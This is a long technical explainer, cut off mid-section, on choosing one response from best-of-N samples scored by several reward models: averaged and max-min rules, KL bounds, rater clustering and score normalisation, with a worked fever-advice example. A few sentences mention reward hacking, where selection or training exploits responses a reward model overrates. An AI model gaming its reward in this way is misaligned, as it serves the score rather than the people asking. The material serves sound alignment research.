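# Choosing one response from several samples to serve multiple reward functions

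## How one response is chosen from several samples

Best-of-N sampling improves the output of a language model without changing the model. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and a program draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different response on each run. As Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the algorithm draws N responses to the prompt independently, scores each with a reward model, and returns the response with the highest score. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

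A fixed model, called the base model, generates N responses to one prompt, and these form the candidate pool. Users often want different things from a response, and developers usually want several things at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so one score per candidate may not be enough. A developer can instead train M reward models, one for each group of users or each criterion, and give every candidate M scores. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so "group" can stand for either. Only one response goes back to the user, so a rule must choose it using these scores. Choosing a good rule is difficult when nobody knows which preferences the user holds.

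### Where a score comes from

A reward function r(x, y) scores how well the response y to the prompt x serves a group. Nobody can write down such a function for helpfulness, so developers estimate it from people's comparisons of responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt was about the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. A reward model is a network fitted to many such judgments, usually a language model modified so that its last layer outputs a single number.

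The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected.

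The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score a reward model gives does not change how well the model fits the data. With a single reward model this does not matter, because the ranking of the candidates stays the same. But a rule that compares one group's score with another's needs the scores to be on a common scale, and this training does not ensure that.

### Three rules and an invented example

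In the formulas, the candidates are y₁, y₂ and so on, and the reward models are r₁, r₂ and so on. "argmax" means the candidate that maximizes the expression after it.

- Single-reward selection: argmaxᵢ rₖ(x, yᵢ), for one fixed group k.
- Averaged selection: argmaxᵢ Σₘ wₘ rₘ(x, yᵢ), where the weights wₘ are at least zero and add up to 1. With equal weights each is 1/M.
- Max-min selection: argmaxᵢ minₘ rₘ(x, yᵢ). The lowest of a response's M rewards is its worst-group reward, and the rule returns the candidate for which this is highest.

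An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. Group 1 wants a direct instruction, group 2 wants the reasons behind it, and group 3 wants to know when to see a doctor. The base model gives four responses. A is a one-line instruction, B is direct and well explained but has little on warning signs, C has some of everything, and D is mostly warnings. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 is assumed to mean the same for each group.

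| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Selection by group 1's reward returns A, which beats B by only 0.05 for group 1 and leaves both other groups at 0.20. The equal-weight average returns B, which has a mean of 0.67 but gives group 3 just 0.30. Max-min selection returns C, because no group falls below 0.50. C is no group's favourite, since groups 1, 2 and 3 would choose A, B and D respectively. It also has a lower mean than B or D.

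### What "unknown preferences" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different situations, and a rule that suits one of them may be wrong for another.

The user may belong to exactly one of the M groups, with the system unable to identify which. The user's rewards are then the values in one column of the table, so returning B gives this user 0.80, 0.90 or 0.30, depending on the group.

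Or the user may care about several things to different degrees. In *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024) start from criteria such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness, and observe that it is often hard to know how much a person weighs one against another. In this case of unknown weights, the user's reward is a mixture Σₘ wₘ rₘ. In the fever example, a parent who cares equally about a direct instruction and about warnings, and not at all about reasons, values D at 0.65 and B at 0.55. A parent with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 values D at 0.47 and B at 0.78. Belonging to a single group is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

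*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) reviews several research teams' attempts to set the weights. One approach searches for good weights on a validation set, but these can work poorly when later prompts differ from those in the set. Another learns to predict the weights from a user's earlier conversations, which a new user does not have. Using demographic data instead may not solve this problem, because work cited in the paper found that such data do not necessarily predict what an individual wants.

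A provider may also know what share of users belongs to each group without knowing which group a particular user belongs to. Suppose 70% of the parents who ask belong to group 1, 20% to group 2 and 10% to group 3. The expected reward is then 0.77 for B, 0.66 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.46 for D. Choosing the response with the highest expected reward is the same as averaged selection with the population shares as weights. If the shares of groups 1 and 3 were swapped, D would have the highest expected reward, at 0.76. Knowing the shares does not settle whether expected reward is the right goal. Under the first set of shares, B is chosen and parents in group 3 get a reward of 0.30.

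Finally, the user's reward may lie outside the set. A parent who needs very simple language might value C at 0.10. Any mixture of the three columns gives C a value between 0.50 and 0.60, so no choice of weights reproduces this parent's reward, and a guarantee for every mixture does not cover this parent. The same problem affects ordinary users when a reward model is inaccurate, because the column meant to represent them differs from what they want.

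### All three rules are best-of-N

Each of the three rules gives every candidate a single score s(x, y), which is one group's reward, a weighted mean of the groups' rewards, or their minimum. The rule then picks the candidate with the highest score, as in ordinary best-of-N. Any theorem that holds for best-of-N with an arbitrary score therefore holds for all three rules.

The theorem that researchers use most concerns how far selection moves the output away from the base model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives response y, and π_N(y | x) the probability that best-of-N returns it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average, over responses that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of their ratio:

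KL(π_N ‖ π) = E[log(π_N(y | x) / π(y | x))], with y drawn from π_N.

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as selection favours responses that the base model rarely gives. Developers want it small, because a small divergence implies that the base model's abilities largely survive. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for every prompt

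KL(π_N ‖ π) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256. It depends only on N, not on the score.

A short calculation shows why when scores vary continuously and never tie. Let u be the fraction of base-model responses that score below y. For a response drawn from the base model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N responses has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability uᴺ, so its rank has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. This density equals the ratio π_N/π, a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states in general form as a lemma. The logarithm of the ratio is log N + (N − 1) log u. Under the density N·uᴺ⁻¹, the average of log u is −1/N, so the average log ratio is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. The calculation uses only ranks, so the result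 is the same whether s is one group's reward, a mean or a minimum.

Many earlier papers treated the formula as an equality in all cases. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model that gives two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only when all N draws produce it, so it returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N.

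*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible responses, no two of them share a score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Real models only approximate these conditions. According to Beirami and colleagues, if no single response has a probability above δ, the formula differs from the true value by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 for N = 16 and δ = one in a million. Long, open-ended answers have such low probabilities, but short factual ones do not, and for "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 samples.

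Two further results carry over in the same way. A response that best-of-N returns beats a fresh response from the base model with probability at most N/(N + 1), or 80% for N = 4, because the best of N + 1 draws is equally likely to be any one of them. If the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Mroueh's bound on the gain in mean score is σ times the square root of 2(log N − (N − 1)/N). This is about 1.9σ for 16 samples and 3.0σ for 256, so taking sixteen times as many samples raises the bound by only a little over half.

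Both results measure success by s. Max-min selection with four samples can beat the base model on worst-group reward 80% of the time, yet group 1 may prefer one of the unselected responses. Similarly, the shared KL bound caps every rule's divergence from the base model at the same level, even though the rules favour different responses.

### What selection costs, and why it can replace retraining

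All three rules need the same N samples, but single-reward selection makes N reward-model calls, while the other two make N × M, where M is the number of groups. With 16 samples and three groups, that is 16 calls against 48. The extra calls usually take less compute than extra samples of the same length, because a reward model reads a finished response once, while the base model generates it one token at a time. Once every sample has its scores, a developer can apply all three rules to the same pool and compare the results with almost no further compute.

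Large pools take a lot of computation under any selection rule. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used up to 12,500 samples per prompt in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Generating and scoring them for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, even though the base model had only 1.4 billion parameters. A larger pool also makes it more likely that the selected response is one the reward model has mistakenly overrated, a problem known as reward hacking.

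The alternative is to train the preferences into the model. This replaces the extra computation on each query with a single training run, which is worthwhile when the preferences are fixed and many people share them, but not when every group or new set of weights requires another run. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls retraining a large model for each configuration of preferences infeasible. Many users of a model also have no way to retrain it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's in-car assistant to feedback from its own drivers. Best-of-N needs only samples from the model, so it works through an interface that provides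 nothing else. However, it cannot return a response that the base model did not produce. In the fever example, no selection rule can give all three groups 0.80, because no candidate in the pool does.

Averaging and taking the minimum were both in use before they were applied to groups in this way. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared best-of-N using a single reward model, the mean of several, and the minimum of several. Their reward models were five copies of one model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and taking the minimum guarded against a copy that scored a response too high. In May 2024, Ramesh and colleagues' *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* applied the max-min objective to groups of people, but during training. Later that year, Yoon and colleagues' paper on group robust best-of-K (K is the N used here), presented at a workshop of the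 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, introduced the max-min rule for choosing among finished samples, with a separate reward model for each criterion.

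## Where the reward functions come from and how their scores are compared

In the fever example, the three groups and their scores were already given. In practice, a developer has to decide which reward functions to build, gather data for each, and find a way to compare their scores.

### Separate criteria

The simplest method is to ask raters a different question for each reward function. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used two datasets from the AI company Anthropic. One has about 44,000 pairs of replies in which raters marked the more helpful reply, and the other has about 42,000 pairs in which they marked the more harmless one. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on one half and kept the other half for training the language model.

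An earlier team fitted a single reward model to both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wang and colleagues report that this led to reward hacking on harmlessness, and that the team had to change the share of helpfulness data to get around it. With two reward models, a developer can change the weights when selecting a response, without changing the data.

### Groups of raters

Raters also disagree when they all answer the same question. A reward model fitted to everyone's answers learns an average of the preferences of different groups of raters, weighted by the number of labels each group supplied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an implicit aggregation rule and warns that it does not reflect society's preferences when the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors.

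Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyzed how pooling preference data from different groups affects a minority. Let η(u) be group u's share of the data and pᵤ the probability that a member of the group prefers y to y′. With unlimited data, the pooled model reproduces the mixture Σᵤ η(u) pᵤ. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority that prefers y nine times in ten, and 20% to a minority that prefers y′ nine times in ten. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a score lead of 1.05 for y. Separate models would give y a lead of 2.20 for the majority and y′ the same lead for the minority, so pooling roughly halves the majority's margin and reverses the minority's preference.

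For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, they prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled parameters φ* and the parameters φᵤ that fit group u:

‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D).

Here D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preference distributions. With more groups, ε is how much farther u lies from some other group than the rest do, and the bound applies only if ε is positive. The factor 1 − η(u) arises in the two-group case because the pooled probability differs from group u's own by exactly 1 − η(u) times the difference between the groups. If group u supplies 10% of the data, the pooled probability lies 90% of the way from u's own to the other group's, and adding more data of the same composition does not reduce this gap.

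To measure the effect, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences and trained a single reward model on each of several mixtures of their choices. With equal numbers of users, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At two to one, it predicted 73% of the majority's choices and 49% of the minority's, and at ten to one, 72% and 42%. Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had already occurred at two to one, where the model predicted their choices no better than chance.

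If nobody recorded which group each rater belongs to, a developer has to infer the groups from the raters' choices. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation. The developer fixes the number of groups M, starts with M reward models, and then alternates between guessing each rater's group and refitting the models until the groups stop changing.

1. E-step: for each rater and each reward model, multiply the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the model gives to the rater's recorded choices. Assign the rater to the model with the largest product.
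2. M-step: retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the raters now assigned to it, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

If a rater's three choices have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under model 1, and 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 under model 2, the procedure puts the rater in group 1, because the product of the probabilities is higher under model 1 (0.34 versus 0.18). In a test with 60 simulated raters, 30 from each of two groups, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. The test was a favourable case because the researchers had set M to two, the true number of groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a related expectation-maximisation method has no guarantees.

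The choice of M is a compromise. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, cluster raters by the same likelihood criterion and prove an error bound. One term of the bound grows with the number of clusters because each model has less data, while another shrinks because the members of each cluster are more alike. The paper also fits a model to each rater, combining a representation of the responses shared by all raters with a short vector of personal weights. These personal models can also vote on the candidates.

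Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a language model with their two reward models. At each step, training raised the expected reward of the group whose expected reward was lowest. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward model, fitted to data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one, won 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The training objective also differs from max-min selection in that it uses the lowest of the groups' average rewards over many prompts, rather than the lowest reward for each single response.

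### When the groups cannot be recovered

Clustering requires knowing which comparisons came from the same rater. Without these links, even unlimited data may not reveal the groups. For example, suppose half the raters in one population rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In another population, half rank them a, c, b and half rank them b, c, a. Raters split evenly on every pair in both populations, so anonymous comparisons look identical. But only b is never ranked last in the first population, and only c is never ranked last in the second, so a max-min rule applied to the ranks should return different responses.

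According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a developer needs at least two comparisons linked to the same rater. Linked comparisons would distinguish the two populations in this example, because a rater who prefers a to b also prefers b to c in the first population but c to b in the second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions richer feedback as another solution. Here, asking each rater for a favourite among the three would be enough.

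Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept this limit and do not look for the true groups. They fit a small ensemble of reward functions, with weights that add up to 1, so that the functions' votes match the raters' votes. If 70% of raters prefer y to y′, functions with about 70% of the weight should score y higher. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

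E[(p̂(x, y, y′) − p(x, y, y′))²] ≤ ε,

where p is the share of raters who prefer y, p̂ is the total weight of the functions that score y higher, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of base-model responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. An approximately calibrated ensemble can still be small, with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε. If each rater's preferences match some reward function, we can draw k raters at random, as in an opinion poll, and give their functions equal weight. The expected squared error on a pair is then p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so some draw of k = 1/(4ε) raters achieves ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 25 functions.

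Nobody observes these functions, so the researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model to predict the vote shares and each later one to predict the ensemble's remaining error, recomputing the weights after each addition. They trained eight models on each of four datasets with several ratings per pair. On unseen prompts, ensembles of two to four models often had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models. A single function always gives its whole vote to one response, so its squared error is at least 0.09 on a pair where the ratings split 70–30.

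Calibration concerns only which of two responses each function scores higher. Votes from the ensemble can therefore be counted without rescaling, but averaging its scores or taking their minimum still requires a common scale. The ensemble's members also do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people, so a high minimum score does not guarantee that the worst-off group is well served.

### Learning to select without a reward function

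*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies the case where no reward function is given. Each training example consists of a prompt, k responses from the base model, and labels showing which responses are acceptable. The true reward function assigns 1 to acceptable responses and 0 to all others, and it belongs to a known class R of possible reward functions. For every prompt, the base model gives an acceptable response with probability at least γ.

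Fitting a reward function from R and running best-of-N with it can fail. Suppose there are only two possible responses. Every function in R gives the first a 1, meaning acceptable, on every prompt, while the second may or may not be acceptable, depending on the prompt. On an unseen prompt, the fitted function may give both responses a 1, and an unlucky tie-break then returns an unacceptable one. This task can be solved without training data by returning the first response whenever the pool contains it and the second otherwise. The pool almost certainly contains an acceptable response, so if it contains only the second, the second is almost certainly acceptable.

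Their method trains a comparator on pairs in which exactly one response is acceptable, instead of learning to score each response. To select a response, it runs the comparator on every pair in the pool, gives the winner of each pair a point, and returns a response with the most points. If the pool contains at least one acceptable response and the comparator is right on every pair with exactly one acceptable response, the method returns an acceptable response. Suppose the pool has G acceptable responses and B unacceptable ones. Each acceptable response beats all B unacceptable ones, so it has at least B points. Each unacceptable response loses to all G acceptable ones and can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 points.

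For a failure rate of ε, the pool needs (1/γ) log(2/ε) candidates. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, that is 19 candidates, and the tournament then takes 171 comparisons. Whether training can succeed depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension of R. It is defined using sets of triples, each containing a prompt and two responses. R shatters such a set if, for every way of labeling one response in each triple as good, some function in R accepts all the responses labeled good and rejects all the others. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set that R shatters. They prove that the task is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. In the two-response example, it is 0. The number of training prompts that suffices grows roughly as k²/ε times the dimension.

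The theory assumes a single true reward. A developer could apply it to several groups by calling a response acceptable only if every group accepts it, provided the base model produces such responses often enough. If each group in the fever example accepts any score of at least 0.50, only C is acceptable.

### What the choice of reward functions decides

A guarantee covers only the listed reward functions and their mixtures, so it did not cover the parent who needs very simple language. The list also affects which response is chosen, in a different way for each rule.

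If a developer splits group 3, the parents who want to know when to see a doctor, into mothers and fathers, and the two reward models are identical, each candidate's lowest score stays the same, so max-min selection still returns C. The equal-weight average, however, now counts warnings twice. This gives D a mean of 0.66 and B a mean of 0.58, so averaged selection switches from B to D. Halving the weight of each copy prevents this, but the developer first has to notice the duplication, which is harder when two criteria only partly overlap.

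Suppose a fourth group, representing people who dislike nearly all medical advice from a machine, is added to the original three. It scores A at 0.15, B at 0.10, and C and D at 0.05. Each response's lowest score now comes from this group, so it alone determines the max-min choice, which becomes A, the response with the lowest mean among the original groups. Averaged selection still returns B because the new scores change the differences between the means only slightly.

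Raters can exploit this sensitivity. In an example from Park and colleagues, each rater gives probabilities to two answers, and the system takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 1. One rater believes in a 60–40 split, and all the others believe in 20–80. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33–67. If the lone rater claims 87–13 instead, the result is the 60–40 split that rater wanted.

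Halpern and colleagues show that removing outliers from an ensemble gives partial protection against extreme reward functions. They measure how often a function disagrees with a random rater about the order of a random pair. For any β ≥ 2, a function is an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate plus (β + 1)√ε. In an ε-calibrated ensemble, the outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), and removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². The bound is loose, because with ε = 0.0001, β = 5 and a lowest achievable rate of 15%, this rule removes only functions that disagree with raters more than 81% of the time, and the error can rise to 0.07. Less extreme functions remain, and any of them can still determine the minimum.

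### Why raw scores are not comparable

Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores, and Wang and colleagues point out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. One model's constants need not match another's. The table shows what happens in the fever example when group 3's scores rise by 0.25 or when they double.

| Candidate | Lowest score | Lowest, group 3 plus 0.25 | Mean | Mean, group 3 doubled |
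|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Adding the constant changes the max-min choice from C to B. It raises every mean by 0.08, so averaging still selects B. Doubling changes the averaged choice from B to D and the max-min choice to B, whose lowest score becomes 0.60.

The scale is less arbitrary than the constant, because a lead of 1 always means a 73% chance of being preferred. But this unit measures how consistently raters choose, not how much the choice matters to them, and raters may agree more closely about something trivial than about something serious. If 73% majorities in group 3 grew to 88%, the group's score leads would double from 1 to 2, and it would have twice the influence on averaged selection.

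### Standardising within the pool

One remedy is to measure each score in standard deviations from its group's average over the candidate pool:

zₘ(yᵢ) = (rₘ(x, yᵢ) − μₘ) / sₘ,

where μₘ and sₘ are the mean and standard deviation of group m's scores for the N candidates. *DARC* (2026), a method for selecting responses when scorers disagree, normalises each scorer in this way for each prompt. *GDPO* (2026) does the same during training, standardising each reward before adding them up. If the developer adds first and standardises afterwards, as *Decomposer* (2026) explains, the reward with the largest variance can dominate the sum.

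On standardised scores, max-min selection returns C and averaged selection returns B, whether or not group 3's scores have been shifted or doubled, because both changes cancel out in the formula.

Standardising scores can cause problems when a group is nearly indifferent between the responses. Suppose group 3 likes all four responses and scores A, B, C and D at 0.952, 0.950, 0.951 and 0.953. On raw scores, max-min selection returns B, whose lowest score from any group is 0.80. Standardising gives group 3's scores the same spread as the other groups' scores. This puts B 1.16 standard deviations below group 3's average, and max-min selection returns C instead. Switching from B to C lowers group 1's raw score by 0.25 and group 2's by 0.40, while raising group 3's by only 0.001.

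A common safeguard is to add a small number ε to the denominator, making it sₘ + ε. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this for rewards that are nearly constant. In this example, B wins again with ε = 0.01, but C still wins with ε = 0.000001, which is enough to prevent division by zero. The developer therefore has to decide how small a difference is too small to count, and that again depends on the scale of the scores.

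Min-max scaling, (r − min)/(max − min), has the same weakness. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, applies it within each sampled set, so an objective that is exactly constant across the set does not favour any candidate. But *EmoReward* (2026), which compares seven video-generation policies on this scale, warns that small raw differences can produce large changes in the scaled values. Min-max scaling also causes a problem for max-min selection, because any candidate that is some group's least favourite gets a 0, and if every candidate is some group's least favourite, they all tie.

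Standardised scores also depend on which other candidates are in the pool. For example, we can add response E, an even curter instruction with scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.00, to the original table. Its lowest raw score is 0, so max-min selection would not choose it. But it raises group 1's average and lowers group 3's, which makes C look worse and B look better. Max-min selection on standardised scores then switches from C to B.

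### Ranks and quantiles

A developer can instead ask what fraction of the base model's responses a candidate beats in a group's eyes. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call this the calibrated reward:

qₘ(y) = P(rₘ(x, z) < rₘ(x, y)) + ½ P(rₘ(x, z) = rₘ(x, y)), with z drawn from the base model.

A response's percentile rank stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of rₘ, including nonlinear ones. If no two responses share a score, the rank is the fraction u from the KL calculation, so its values for base-model responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every group and every prompt. This is useful when the shape of the score distribution changes between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for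 Inference Time Optimization* (2025) likewise uses a percentile as its benchmark because reward scales vary dramatically across prompts.

The quantile must be estimated from K base-model samples. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) for all responses at once. At 95% confidence, this bound is 0.14 for K = 100, the number Balashankar and colleagues used, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 samples. Using only the ranks within a small pool takes less computation but is coarse. In the fever example, B and C tie because each one's worst rank in any group is third out of four.

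Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the differences between them. If group 3 has the nearly equal scores from the earlier example, B ranks last for that group and max-min selection again returns C, now with no ε to correct it. A response at a high quantile may also still be poor if the base model serves a group badly. For example, if only one response in twenty mentions warning signs, even a vague mention reaches the 95th percentile for group 3.

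### The gap to a reference response

Wang and colleagues remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting the score of a reference response for the same prompt. They then pass each gap through a log-sigmoid and add up the results:

u(x, y) = Σₘ log σ(rₘ(x, y) − rₘ(x, yₘʳᵉᶠ)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ of the gap is the probability that a rater prefers y to the reference on criterion m. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If judgements on different criteria are independent given the prompt and response, this product is the probability that y beats the reference on every criterion.

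In an example from the paper, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both criteria, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw reward gaps add up to 4.39 for each response, so averaging ranks them equally. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum ranks the balanced response higher.

Tests of the method used best-of-N on pools of up to 191 responses, with the estimated median reward of base-model responses as the reference for both criteria. A selected response counted as a success if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the base model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Summing the transformed scores succeeded more often than the best of nine weighted averages of the raw scores. In a training experiment on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward.

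If the reference is too low, the curve flattens early and good responses get nearly the same score. If it is too high, the curve is nearly straight and the sum behaves like an ordinary average. For a single criterion, Wang and colleagues found that the 85th-percentile score among base-model responses was a good default reference, but for harmlessness they set it using variations on "I can't answer that".

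The log-sigmoid does not affect max-min selection, because applying the same increasing function to every group's gap does not change which candidate has the highest minimum. Only the subtraction can change the result, and it can give one group a veto. In the fever example, max-min selection returns C when each group's reference is its median score. When response A is the reference for all groups, A's gaps are all zero and every other candidate has a negative gap for group 1, so the rule returns A.

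### Loss relative to each group's best candidate

Another way to remove the constant is to ask how much each group gives up compared with its favourite in the pool. This is the group's regret:

Lₘ(yᵢ) = maxⱼ rₘ(x, yⱼ) − rₘ(x, yᵢ).

Minimax regret returns the candidate whose largest regret is smallest. In the fever example the largest regrets are 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.45 for D, so it returns C. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, a training method with the same objective across subgroups. Minimising the average regret is the same as averaged selection, because each group's best score does not depend on which candidate is picked.

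Minimax regret handles the indifferent group well. When group 3's scores are nearly equal, its regret is at most 0.003 for any candidate, and the rule returns B. But the rule is still sensitive to scale, since doubling group 3's original scores changes the choice from C to D. The result also depends on candidates it doesn't choose. Removing D from the original pool would lower group 3's best score from 0.90 to 0.60 and its regret for B from 0.60 to 0.30, so the rule would return B instead of C.

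### Which comparisons each rule needs

The table lists changes to the groups' scores and shows whether each rule would always choose the same response afterwards. The constants, multiples and curves may differ from prompt to prompt.

| Change to the scores | Single reward | Average | Max-min | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant added for all groups | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
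| Same positive multiple for all groups | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| A different constant for each group | Same choice | Same choice | Can change | Same choice |
| A different positive multiple for each group | Same choice | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Same increasing curve for all groups | Same choice | Can change | Same choice | Can change |
| A different increasing curve for each group | Same choice | Can change | Can change | Can change |

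Welfare economists call this problem the interpersonal comparability of utility. Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) distinguishes comparisons of levels from comparisons of units. Comparing levels means judging, for instance, whether group 3 is worse off with B than group 1 is. Comparing units means judging whether group 3 would gain more from a switch to D than group 2 would lose. Maximising the minimum requires only comparable levels, while maximising the sum requires only comparable units. Chakraborty and colleagues take their max-min objective from Sen's discussion of the egalitarian rule, but reward models trained on pairwise choices do not provide the comparable levels it requires.

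The argument for averaging also has a gap. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends summing utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must maximise the sum of individual utilities. But treating people symmetrically requires a unit of utility that means the same for each person, and a unit based on how consistently each person chooses may not be comparable in this way.

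If neither levels nor units are comparable, a different increasing function may transform each group's scores, and only single-reward selection is certain to pick the same response afterward. This fits Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which applies to rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking. Arrow proved that such a rule must always follow one fixed person if it respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options using only how people rank those two. Sen showed that the result still holds when numbers replace the rankings, as long as the numbers are not comparable between people. Standardising, ranking and minimax regret avoid the theorem by letting other candidates influence the comparison between two, which is why E and D could change the outcome without winning.

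## Selection by a single reward or by the average

When scores are correct and on a common scale, selecting by a single reward and selecting by the average both have exact guarantees. Neither guarantee protects every group, even with better reward models.

### Selecting for one group

Single-reward selection picks the response in the pool with the highest reward for one chosen group, so no other rule can serve that group better. It is the right rule when the system knows which group the user belongs to. The other groups' rewards for that response depend on how their reward functions relate to the chosen group's.

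In an example with two groups and a pool of 16, each candidate is measured by its quantile among base-model responses. As in the KL calculation, if scores never tie, the highest of N quantiles is at most t with probability tᴺ. Its average is therefore 1 − ∫₀¹ tᴺ dt = N/(N + 1), so group 1's expected quantile is 16/17, or about 0.94.

If group 2's reward is independent of group 1's, group 2 does as well as it would with a single random sample. Its expected quantile is 1/2, and on a quarter of prompts it gets a response from its own bottom quarter. Drawing more samples helps only group 1. If the two groups rank responses in exactly opposite order, the rule returns group 2's worst candidate, with an expected quantile of 1/17, and drawing more samples lowers that quantile further.

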